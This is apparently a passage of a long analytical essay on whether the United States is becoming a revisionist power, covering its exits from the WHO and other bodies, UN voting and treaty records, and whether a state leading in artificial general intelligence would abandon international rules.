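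Ikenberry called Trump more a consequence than a cause of the failings of liberal democracy, which he traced partly to the 2008 financial crisis and to a trading system that had stopped protecting workers. His proposed remedy depended on other leaders, above all Shinzo Abe in Japan and Angela Merkel in Germany, and both had left office by the end of 2021.

In *Further Back to the Future*, Goddard and Newman (2025) argue that a small network of family members, loyalists and very rich businessmen around Trump, which they call a clique, now shapes American foreign policy, much as royal households did in Europe before modern states. Such a clique uses the state's power to collect money and status for itself. Goddard and Newman therefore think it is wrong to judge American policy by whether it serves the United States, as Walt and Ikenberry both do. The clique treats other rulers as equals or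 inferiors according to their standing with the sovereign, and it justifies itself by the leader's exceptional qualities instead of by law. They call the resulting order "neo-royalist".

This would explain conduct that makes little sense as national strategy, such as threatening Canada and Denmark while seeking deals with Russia. Goddard and Newman cite the aircraft that Qatar's royal family gave Trump, and a $1.5 billion property development in Vietnam for which the Trump Organization reportedly avoided the usual permit procedures. Their evidence is less clear in the case of Nvidia. The chip company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of certain revenue in return for access to the Chinese market, so the deal shows a company's dependence on the president more than private enrichment.

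They say they are describing an ideal type, not predicting that it will prevail. The exits from international organisations fit the ideal type poorly, since few brought anyone money or rank. A clique might still welcome the end of rules that apply to every government equally, but so would an ordinary nationalist. The sanctions on the court fit somewhat better because they protected a fellow leader, though Biden's objections show that someone can oppose the warrant without belonging to a clique.

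### Lost budgets and China's gains

The WHO has suffered the clearest damage. It cut its budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. It is losing about 2,400 of the 9,400 people it employed at the start of 2025. The American exit was the largest cause, but other governments were also cutting their aid budgets.

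The remaining members agreed in May 2025 to raise their dues by 20 percent. China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Even if it pays in full, that is $100 million a year, about 15 percent of what the United States used to give. In October 2026, 17 months after the promise, 林 reported that nobody had found a record of any payment.

China has gained influence without replacing the money the United States withdrew. It is now the largest payer of dues to the WHO, although its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). It has also put forward a health official, Song Li, to be the next director-general. The Chinese government says it defends international institutions, which can help it benefit from the American exits. The collection by Leeds and colleagues describes similar shifts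 elsewhere, with China presenting itself as the leader of the move to clean energy and autocracies gaining influence over how UN bodies define human rights.

In a 2025 survey of 24 countries that Walt cites, views of the United States were getting worse and views of China better, but neither country had a clear lead yet. People in eight countries preferred the United States, people in seven preferred China, and people in nine rated the two about equally.

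The climate talks have continued. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said that all other nations were going forward together and that the exit would harm the American economy. Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to cover the American share of the climate secretariat's budget, as it had during Trump's first term. That money would help keep the secretariat running but would not reduce the emissions of the United States, which is the second-largest source of greenhouse gases today and the largest in history, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

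### What Washington has built instead

The administration wants to deal directly with other governments on disease surveillance instead of working through the WHO. In December 2025, the State Department signed health agreements with dozens of countries. One of the first offered Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years, but a Kenyan court soon suspended the parts about sharing health data.

Bilateral agreements can work for aid, which needs only two governments, but they are a poor substitute for an early-warning system. Each of the WHO's 194 members could report an outbreak once and reach all the others. The United States would need 193 separate agreements for the same coverage, and the world would need 18,721 if every country did the same. In 2019, an agreement with China would have mattered most. When the United States left the WHO, American officials admitted that they had not yet worked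 out how to replace the data from other countries that can give early warning of a pandemic.

Trump's most ambitious new institution is the Board of Peace, whose charter he launched in Davos on the day the WHO exit became final. The Security Council had welcomed the board two months earlier as a body to oversee Gaza, but the charter gives it the much wider task of settling conflicts. It makes Trump chairman without a fixed term. Other members serve for up to three years at a time, unless they contribute more than $1 billion in the first year. Most western European governments declined to join. The charter combines a personal office with payment for rank, which fits Goddard and Newman's description better than most of the evidence they had when they published their essay, before the charter appeared.

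The health agreements and the board do little to bind the United States, and the administration deliberately left out stronger commitments. Washington can offer money, access or protection under them and later withdraw it, and its partners have no court or vote through which to object. So far, the exits have removed limits on the United States without producing rules that other governments would follow if it became weaker.

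The United States still influences the rules that others are trying to write. In autumn 2026 it blocked a UN declaration on preparing for pandemics, according to *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan source. Erica Schwartz, the head of the American disease-control agency, cited "divisive ideologies" and unresolved disputes over drug patents and the sharing of pathogens. The same disputes have held up a pandemic treaty at the WHO, where the United States no longer takes part.

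## What votes, treaties and withdrawals show about the United States

Walt and Ikenberry based their charges against the United States on selected events, and a defender could select others. A fairer test would apply the same measures to many states over many years. In *Contesting Revisionism*, Chan and colleagues tried to provide such a test for the United States and China. They separate "hard" revisionism, in which a state uses war and conquest, from "soft" revisionism, in which it tries to change institutions. They consider the soft kind more likely today. Since it involves no invasion, researchers need other evidence of it.

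The book's indicators are official statements, participation in institutions, and votes at the United Nations. According to Duck of Minerva's summary, the United States has "some very revisionist coloring" by these standards, at least compared with China.

Governments adapt their statements to their audience, which makes statements weaker evidence than votes, treaties and withdrawals. Those require a government to do something that others can record. In December 2025 the White House published a strategy in which it declared that the United States would no longer hold up the world order. The same month, American diplomats told the UN that their country was "not walking away from the multilateral system", according to *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), a copy of their remarks published by the campaign group Human Rights Voices. Chinese leaders regularly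 declare their support for the UN Charter but have never condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly non-binding. The Assembly holds roll-call votes on about 90 resolutions a year, according to *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. The Diplomat's *In Global Battle for Hearts and Minds, China and Russia Have Edge* (2023) reports that the American side won 14 percent of more than 1,500 votes between 1991 and 2020 in which the United States opposed both China and Russia.

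Voting with the majority in the UN General Assembly shows that a state's position is popular, but a popular position can still be revisionist. In December 1974 the Assembly voted 120 to 6 for a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which would have let governments decide under their own laws how much to pay for foreign property they nationalised. The United States voted against it to defend the existing rules. Most members of the Assembly are developing countries that have wanted different economic rules for decades, so a state that usually votes with them may be voting for change.

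Agreement rates also do not show why agreement changed. If the United States and France vote alike on 60 of 90 resolutions one year and 50 of 90 the next, their agreement rate falls from 67 to 56 percent. Either country could have changed its position, or the Assembly could have voted on different subjects.

Political scientists deal with this by estimating ideal points, which place each state on a line according to its votes. In a simplified version of the method, the probability that a state votes yes is

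P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(x − c))).

Here x is the state's position on the line, c is the position at which a state is equally likely to vote yes or no, and b measures how sharply the resolution divides states. If a resolution has c = 0 and b = 2, a state at −1 votes yes with a probability of 88 percent, and a state at +2 with a probability of about 2 percent. Researchers know only the votes, so they look for the values of x for each state, and of b and c for each resolution, that together best fit the record.

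Researchers compare one year with another by using resolutions that are repeated every year in the same words. Erik Voeten, who maintains a widely used database of these estimates, calls such resolutions a kind of glue. If the text is the same, b and c are the same too, so a state that switches from yes to no must have moved.

Using the method, Voeten found in *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026) that 104 countries, including the main American allies, did not change a single vote on a repeated resolution in 2025. Most others changed one or two. The United States changed 12, more than in any earlier year. It had changed 4 in 2018 and 3 in 2019, and Joe Biden's government later reversed 5 of those 7. Voeten was responding to a Guardian article that had found countries voting less often with the United States and more often with China, and had concluded that the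 world was moving towards Beijing.

On this line the United States has long been near one end, while China is on the other side of the middle, among many developing countries. In 2025 the United States moved much further out, and Israel and Argentina had the closest positions to it. Voeten's count of changed votes is close to the comparison Barber asked for, between the leading state and its own past, and it is the clearest numerical sign that American policy has changed.

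### What roll calls leave out

The UN General Assembly passes 70 to 80 percent of its resolutions without a vote, according to *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated* (Coggins and Morse, 2024). These include resolutions that Washington considered very important, such as those on human rights in North Korea and the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. But nearly a quarter of the roll-call votes are on resolutions about Israel and the Palestinians, most of which the United States opposes.

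Coggins and Morse conclude that Americans overestimate their country's isolation. A state can look more isolated in roll-call votes than it does across all resolutions. If the Assembly passes 300 resolutions in a year, 90 of them by roll call, and a state opposes 75 of those 90, it opposes 83 percent of the roll-call resolutions but only 25 percent of the total. Coggins and Morse wrote before Donald Trump's second term, however, and his government has since opposed kinds of resolutions that used to cause no dispute. In March 2025 it voted against creating an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, and in the debate it denounced the UN development goals that the United States had accepted in 2015.

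The United States defends such votes as protecting an older order. The diplomats who denied walking away said they wanted the UN to return to its core mission of keeping peace and security. This defence is at least consistent for resolutions on development or social policy. A government can believe in the 1945 Charter and think the Assembly has added too much to it, though Voeten's method would still record a large move.

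The argument that the United States is defending the original rules fails for Ukraine. On 24 February 2025 it voted against a resolution that condemned the Russian invasion. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua also voted against, as did Hungary, which voted differently from the rest of the European Union, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Power politics and the fear factor*. China abstained. Few rules are older or more central to the UN than the ban on taking territory by force. American officials said they were trying to make peace easier to negotiate, which may explain the vote but does not make it a defence of the original rules. A roll call records "no" whether or not a vote defends those rules, so one has to read the resolution to tell the difference.

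### Signed and never ratified

The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of the 100 senators can stop a president from ratifying one he has signed. Several treaties that American diplomats helped to write have remained unratified for decades.

| Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1998, not ratified |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | Signed 1977, not ratified | Ratified 2001 |
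| Discrimination against women | Signed 1980, not ratified | Ratified 1980 |
| Rights of the child | Signed 1995, not ratified | Ratified 1992 |
| Rights of people with disabilities | Signed 2009, not ratified | Ratified 2008 |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| Biological diversity | Signed 1993, not ratified | Ratified 1993 |
| Law of the sea | Not signed | Ratified 1996 |

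The United States has ratified three of the UN's nine core human-rights treaties and signed four more, while China has ratified six and signed one more. Few people who study China's courts or prisons would conclude from this count that it supports human rights more than the United States does. As Georgetown University's *The United Nations in China’s Foreign Policy* notes, China has signed but not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which protects free speech and fair trials. In 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, although China had long since ratified the treaties against torture and racial discrimination.

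China's response to a ruling under the law of the sea convention is the clearest example of a state joining a treaty and ignoring it. In 2016 a tribunal set up under the convention rejected China's most sweeping claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part in the case or accept the result. The United States never joined the convention, but the US Navy treats most of its navigation rules as binding custom.

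Failure to ratify is also weak evidence that a state has changed its position. The disability treaty drew heavily on American law, but in 2012 the Senate vote of 61 to 38 fell short of the required two-thirds because opponents feared foreign interference. The United States kept its own law afterwards. A state that stays out of a treaty for forty years may be seeking exemption, but it has not turned against a rule it once accepted. Bolton's 2002 letter about the International Criminal Court was a change of policy, but a table of ratifications would not show it.

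### How rare withdrawals are

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) provides the fullest record of departures. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives, then checked other records, for every case since 1914 in which a state left an international organisation or its fellow members suspended it. They counted only formal bodies with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About four-fifths were withdrawals, with 387 up to 2022, or between three and four a year worldwide.

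Withdrawals have not become more common, but they have come in clusters. Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN agencies around 1950. Both groups were rejecting institutions in which their opponents had more influence, whereas the United States has been leaving bodies that it paid for and helped to found.

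By this definition, Trump's list of 66 exits includes only a few of the roughly 90 formal organisations to which the United States belongs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name four, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies on the list are forums, funds, coalitions or parts of the UN. Four withdrawals would still be very unusual for one state, because all countries together average as many in a year, and the four do not include the World Health Organization or UNESCO.

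The record stops in 2022. Its compilers acknowledge in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that later exits may not follow the old pattern.

### Who leaves, and what they get

States are more likely to withdraw from an international organisation when their preferences have moved away from other members' or when they are losing power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain both patterns as a result of bargaining. A state first tries to change the organisation from inside, with votes, money and diplomacy. If that fails, it may threaten to leave. A declining state has reason to make that threat soon, before it loses value, while a rising state can wait.

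On average, weakening states leave more, which complicates the idea that a leading state leaves when its growing advantage improves its outside option. But that average covers nearly two hundred countries, very few of which have ever led an international order. The American case is also ambiguous, because the United States has lost ground to China while pulling ahead of Europe and Japan. It fits the other half of the finding much better, since it is the most extreme outlier in the Assembly by Voeten's estimates.

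Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist governments, or between withdrawal and an organisation's enforcement powers. Other political scientists dispute the first result and think nationalism does matter. Even if populism or nationalism explains little about withdrawals across a century, it can still explain a great deal about one government's decisions to withdraw.

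States carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave international organisations, but some threats work. The Universal Postal Union sets what postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave it because the rates favoured senders in China. The next year the members agreed to let the United States set higher charges, and it stayed. Allied defence spending also rose faster after Trump threatened in 2018 to leave NATO.

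Actual withdrawal has a poorer record of producing reform. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas judge that exit alone rarely brings deep reform. UNESCO cut its budget and changed its hiring after the United States left in the 1980s, and George W. Bush cited such reforms when the country rejoined in 2003, but he also wanted support for the war in Iraq. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, found that when exits and threats to leave do lead to change, the change often makes the organisation stronger, which may not be what the departing state wanted.

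About half of the states that withdraw later return. The United States has rejoined organisations repeatedly, usually after a change of president. Bargaining explains the postal dispute well, but it is a poor explanation for the January 2026 list of withdrawals because Trump's memorandum named no reforms that would have persuaded him to stay in the cotton committee or the timber organisation.

Leaving an international organisation damages a state's reputation. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) reports that political-risk firms become more likely to downgrade the state and that other states become less willing to sign treaties with it. The state also becomes less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council, though this doesn't affect the United States, which has a permanent seat. Material losses are smaller. The book's chapter on economic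 organisations finds them limited on average, partly because states choose to leave organisations for which they have substitutes.

The effect of a withdrawal on the organisation is harder to predict for a state like the United States. An early draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reports that about one in six withdrawals preceded the death of the organisation, though they did not necessarily cause it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that the exit of a founding member raises the risk of collapse, while the exit of an economically powerful one can help the organisation survive, perhaps because the remaining members agree more. The United States was both a founding member and an economically powerful member of the WHO. A powerful state's departure can also encourage others to leave. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight countries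 followed by 2017. Argentina announced its withdrawal from the WHO about two weeks after Trump announced that of the United States.

Counting exits gives withdrawal from the Lead and Zinc Study Group the same weight as withdrawal from the WHO. It also leaves out the closing of the gold window, the invasion of Iraq and the blockade of the Appellate Body, because the United States remained a member of the institutions concerned.

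### Why one label misleads

Combining the indicators into a single score would place states on one scale from full support of the status quo to complete opposition, an approach Cooley and colleagues object to. Such a scale cannot show what a state is dissatisfied with. It also does not properly place a government that wants more military power to defend the existing rules.

China and the United States each support some parts of the order and challenge others, and each tends to defend the institutions in which its vote counts most. China joined the substitute for the WTO's appeals court and generally upholds the authority of the Security Council, where it has a veto. It rejects outside judgment of how it treats its citizens, and it ignored the tribunal on the South China Sea. It stayed in the World Bank and also founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. More than half of the new bank's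 members also belong to the older Asian Development Bank, which Japan and the United States lead. The United States attacks the trade and criminal courts but stays in the World Bank and the Security Council.

The label also affects how governments treat each other. In a security dilemma, two states that want only safety alarm each other by arming. Duck of Minerva, drawing on Jervis, points out that the dilemma exists only if neither state is revisionist. A government that has labelled its rival revisionist on every subject will see steps that may be defensive as preparations for attack, and it will have little reason to look for subjects on which the two could still agree.

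## Whether a state that leads in AI would overturn existing arrangements

Artificial intelligence might give a state a sudden gain in power, which the United States did not have before its withdrawals since 2017. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them. A state that had either well before its rivals might decide that it no longer needed arrangements it had accepted when it was weaker, as the United States decided about its atomic promises to Britain.

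### Why AI might make the rules unnecessary

The argument has four steps:

1. AI makes the leader's economy grow faster and its armed forces stronger than those of other states.
2. Machines take over work for which the leader used to need foreign workers, suppliers and military bases.
3. The leader can get more by acting alone or through separate deals, so its outside option improves.
4. Once the outside option is good enough, the leader leaves the rules or rewrites them.

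Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, has done the most to develop the second and third steps. In 2020 he predicted that the United States would become a "rogue superpower". *The Age of American Unilateralism* (Beckley 2025), written after Trump's return, argued that automation was making it easier for the country to act as one. AI is replacing foreign call centres, and automated factories let companies bring production home. Drones and long-range missiles let the armed forces strike distant targets with fewer bases abroad. The United States already depended little on trade, with exports at 11 percent of its output against a world average of 30 percent, while about 70 countries relied on its protection. Beckley concluded that the United States had "immense leverage to revise the rules" or abandon them.

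He gives population at least as much weight as AI in his explanation, since the major economies of Eurasia will lose around 200 million workers aged 25 to 49 by 2050 while the American workforce of that age keeps growing. He also thinks the order outlived its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States could therefore have become as unilateral as he predicted even if AI played little part.

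Beckley (2025) also doubts that the United States should use its outside option in full. In *A Free World That Works*, he recommends that Washington sideline or repurpose any international body that does not serve American security, prosperity and leverage, which amounts to hollowing out and conversion. But he points out that Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people and produce 26 percent of its output, which he attributes to their place at the centre of an open trading system. If they retreated to their own continent, they might stay safe but would be much poorer than they could be, so in his account the United States gains more from threatening to leave than from leaving.

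The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes a similar comparison, likening AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest. The Trump administration wants American dominance in AI, partly by exporting American technology. That aim fits badly with the second step of the argument, because a country that plans to dominate through exports still needs foreign customers.

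### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Even a rich and self-sufficient state may have to fear retaliation. It would not if it had what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". People usually imagine a military route to this position. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an economic one, in which the leader grows until everyone else is insignificant. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the analysis speculative.

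Economies have usually grown at roughly constant rates. If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more machines that do the work of people, which would produce more output and pay for still more machines. The growth rate itself would then rise with the size of the economy. Forethought represents this with the equation

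Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. The equation gives infinite output at a certain date, which comes sooner for the larger economy. As the leader approaches its date, the shares change like this:

| Part of the leader's time elapsed | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
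|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 120 | 60 | 67 percent |
| 90 percent | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 99 percent | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

No real economy can follow this curve to infinite output, but the leader would not need to do so to become dominant. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade weakens the argument, since countries that trade with one another grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To prevent that, the United States would first have to produce more than half of the world's output. Forethought thinks it might, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.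 The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious objection. Copying a technology is often faster than discovering it, which is how Japan and later China caught up with richer countries in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, a published graph of the model's performance made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Selling access to a model also lets foreign competitors train their own models on its answers. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

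Forethought describes growth as a path to dominance that breaks no international norms, which is true of growth by itself. But to make its lead last, the leading state's government would have to stop its own companies from selling to most of the world. A WTO member that did so would be relying on the national security exception for a large part of its trade. The leader might therefore have to break the trade rules well before its lead was large enough that it no longer needed them.

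### Simulated leads of 3 to 24 months

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used simulations to ask how long a head start has to be. In his model, one of two economies has an early advantage for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the advantage fades. The gap in technology tends to close as the follower copies and invests. But better technology also makes it easier to put AI to use, and using AI widely provides experience that improves the technology. If hardware is plentiful and neither gap widens by itself, the lead grows when

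βρ > λₓλ_z.

Here β is the effect of use on technology, ρ is the effect of technology on use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise close. Both rates are negative, so their product is positive. If each gap closes at a rate of 0.25, the right side is 0.0625. If the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1, their product is 0.005, which is smaller, so the lead disappears. If each gap closes at 0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9, the product of the feedbacks is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows.

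Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the leader pulled away slowly and ended about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start widened the gap but hardly changed how often the economies converged.

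These percentages are shares of simulated runs, and they depend heavily on the values Sytsma chose to try. The most important number in the model determines whether a technology lead reinforces itself, as it would if AI systems did the research that produced better AI. He drew this number evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, where positive values make the lead self-reinforcing. About five-eighths of the runs therefore assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can control it, and it leaves out alliances and most political responses. It does show that a lead of a few months could be enough if AI research speeds itself up, while even two years would usually not be enough if it doesn't.

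### Dependence on foreign chips and factories

The second step of the argument, that AI reduces the leader's need for other countries, is the easiest to check. So far, developing AI has increased that need. American companies design most of the advanced chips that train AI models, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Much of the memory comes from South Korea. TSMC has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, though most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. Forethought judges that any country making such chips alone would at first suffer a severe loss of productivity, and compares the task to rediscovering everything ASML has learned.

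China has leverage too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. When it restricted exports in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, some carmakers had to stop production temporarily, and the two governments soon agreed to a truce. In a speech that June, Secretary of State Rubio said China had "cornered the market". Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the United States is no longer the only country able to exploit other countries' dependence on it. Beckley lists rare earths, basic chemicals, generic drugs and simple chips among the goods Americans buy from China, but he thinks China would lose more from a complete break.

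Automated mines and factories might eventually solve these problems, an objection that Forethought takes seriously. If growth became very fast, the leader could accept a temporary fall in output while it built its own supply chains, and then overtake everyone. It might not even have to accept that fall, because a leader that could survive without trade could demand terms that preserved its lead.

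But Forethought also describes how AGI could make other countries more useful to the leader. A leader with an abundance of artificial engineers would need factories, machines and workers for them to direct, and most of those are abroad. American companies might, for example, compete to provide AI systems that teach workers in a German factory to build robots. Staying in the international order would then become more valuable to the leader, as would leaving it, and the leader would leave only if the value of leaving rose faster.

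### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China differ because they measure different things. The first three rows of this table come from the Council on Foreign Relations, and the last two come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and the computers that run them.

| Measure | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in top-tier journals, 2022 | Fewer than China | More than 35 percent of the world total | Published research |
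| AI patents granted, 2024–25 | Part of the remaining 30 percent | Nearly 70 percent | Patents of any quality |
| Leading AI researchers | 32 percent | 37 percent | Where they now work |
| Computing power of large AI clusters, 2025 | About 75 percent | About 15 percent | Machines in a partial sample |
| Best AI models, 2023–25 | Ahead | About 7 months behind on average | Time a Chinese model took to match the best American score |

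China leads in researchers and publications, while the United States leads in computing power and finished models. Training a frontier model takes both skilled researchers and many chips, and export controls have limited China's chip supply. If chips became less scarce in China, its larger number of researchers would matter more. The Council expects China to have twice as many researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues.

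The last row is the closest to what Sytsma means by a head start, but it is an average over several years in which the gap varied between about four months and more than a year. It is based on test scores, and a country can match another's scores without having enough computers to offer the model to as many users. It also excludes models that companies have not released, so a government might have an advantage that outsiders cannot see, or might wrongly believe it has one.

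A seven-month lead would be short in most weapons, but whether it is short in AI depends on two uncertainties set out in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence. If it does, a narrow lead could be decisive. If it remains uneven, excellent at mathematics and code but poor at judgment or physical work, the country that uses it most widely may gain more than the one that invents it. The second is how easily others can catch up by copying or theft.

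### A ten-year calculation

The length of the lead affects the decision to leave the rules, as an invented example shows. Suppose that leaving gains the leading state 10 a year while its lead lasts, because others have to accept its terms. After the lead ends, leaving costs it 6 a year, because others no longer trust it and have built arrangements without it. If the lead lasts t years out of ten, the total is

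10t − 6(10 − t) = 16t − 60.

With a three-year lead, the state gains 30 and later loses 42, so leaving makes it 12 worse off. With a six-year lead, it gains 60 and later loses 24, so leaving makes it 36 better off. It breaks even with a lead of 3.75 years.

The break-even lead is always three-eighths of the number of years the government looks ahead, or 7.5 years for a government that looks twenty years ahead. A president who looks only four years ahead would need a lead of a year and a half, and a successor would bear most of the losses.

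A government also has to decide without knowing how long its lead will last. Suppose it thinks the lead will either fade after two years or last all ten. Leaving would lose 28 in the first case and gain 100 in the second, so it has a positive expected value if the chance of the lasting lead exceeds 22 percent. A government could therefore leave while believing that it would probably regret it, which is why the idea of a decisive strategic advantage matters politically even if no state ever obtains one.

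The seven months in the table are the size of the United States' lead over China, whereas t is how long that lead lasts, so the figure can't be used as t. China could remain seven months behind for a decade. But a small lead probably brings less power over others than a large one. If the lead were worth only 2 a year instead of 10, the state would need to keep it for seven and a half years to break even.

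The example omits several things that could reverse the result. It treats the length of the lead as fixed, although rejecting the rules could shorten it, for instance if the Netherlands or Taiwan stopped cooperating on chips. Partners may also retaliate at once instead of waiting for the lead to end. But a state with a large enough lead might avoid the later losses by stopping others from ever catching up. The example also gives the leader only two choices, when it could break a few rules and keep the rest. Finally, it includes no rival that might attack.

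### Rivals that act before the lead is secure

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the others through AI, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on nuclear deterrence. Sytsma's simulations suggest why a rival would want to act early. He tested strong measures to slow the leader after its income had reached five times the follower's. The measures prevented the hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of cases when technological progress sped up further progress, compared with 93 percent when it did not.

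*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects is believable. In its account, neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, and a government would rarely know enough about the other side's progress to justify starting a war. These are serious difficulties for a policy that depends on a clear warning, but a frightened government might still attack without a clear threshold.

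*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when a government would be tempted to attack a rival preventively. The newsletter Import AI quotes the paper's four factors: how power is expected to shift, whether an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three resemble the terms in Powell's model, but the last depends partly on how the leading state behaves. If that state abandons agreements, rivals can more easily believe that it will use its advantage against them.

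Nuclear weapons make both conquest and complete dominance harder. According to LawAI, a research institute, a country with AGI might expect to win any conventional war and be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. But Russia could still destroy that country with nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's whole arsenal before the rival noticed. For example, a rival can protect its command systems from cyberattack by keeping them off any network. If AI improves over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. It might not have time if a single discovery caused a sudden jump, though IAPS thinks steady progress makes such a jump unlikely.

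Even if both the leading state and its rivals have nuclear weapons, the leader could still break trade rules or leave international organisations. Deterrence protects a state's survival, but it does not protect its access to the leader's market or to a court that can rule against the leader. The fourth step of the argument therefore requires much less than a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had nothing close to such an advantage when it closed the gold window or when it disabled the WTO's Appellate Body.

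Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that if each government expects the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, it will race, which could lead to conflict whether or not that expectation is correct. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that a country could survive another reaching AGI first. Resilience would also lower the stakes of the ten-year calculation, because a leading state that expected others to recover would expect to gain less from leaving existing arrangements.

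A leading state has an incentive to keep the rules while it is still vulnerable to attack, so its good conduct at that stage would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. It could try to reassure others by binding itself, for example by letting foreign inspectors see its largest data centres, but it would face the same commitment problem as the United States did with the Baruch Plan.

### American policy on international AI rules

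In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and that the administration intended American AI to remain the world's standard.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told officials to help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and to enforce controls on exports to rivals more strictly. It accused international bodies of proposing burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, some of them shaped by Chinese companies. But it told American diplomats to argue for better approaches in those bodies and did not call for leaving them.

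In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The next month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the same week, Trump proposed at the General Assembly to strengthen an existing rule by using AI to help verify compliance with the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors. In February 2026 the United States endorsed a voluntary declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi.

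China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

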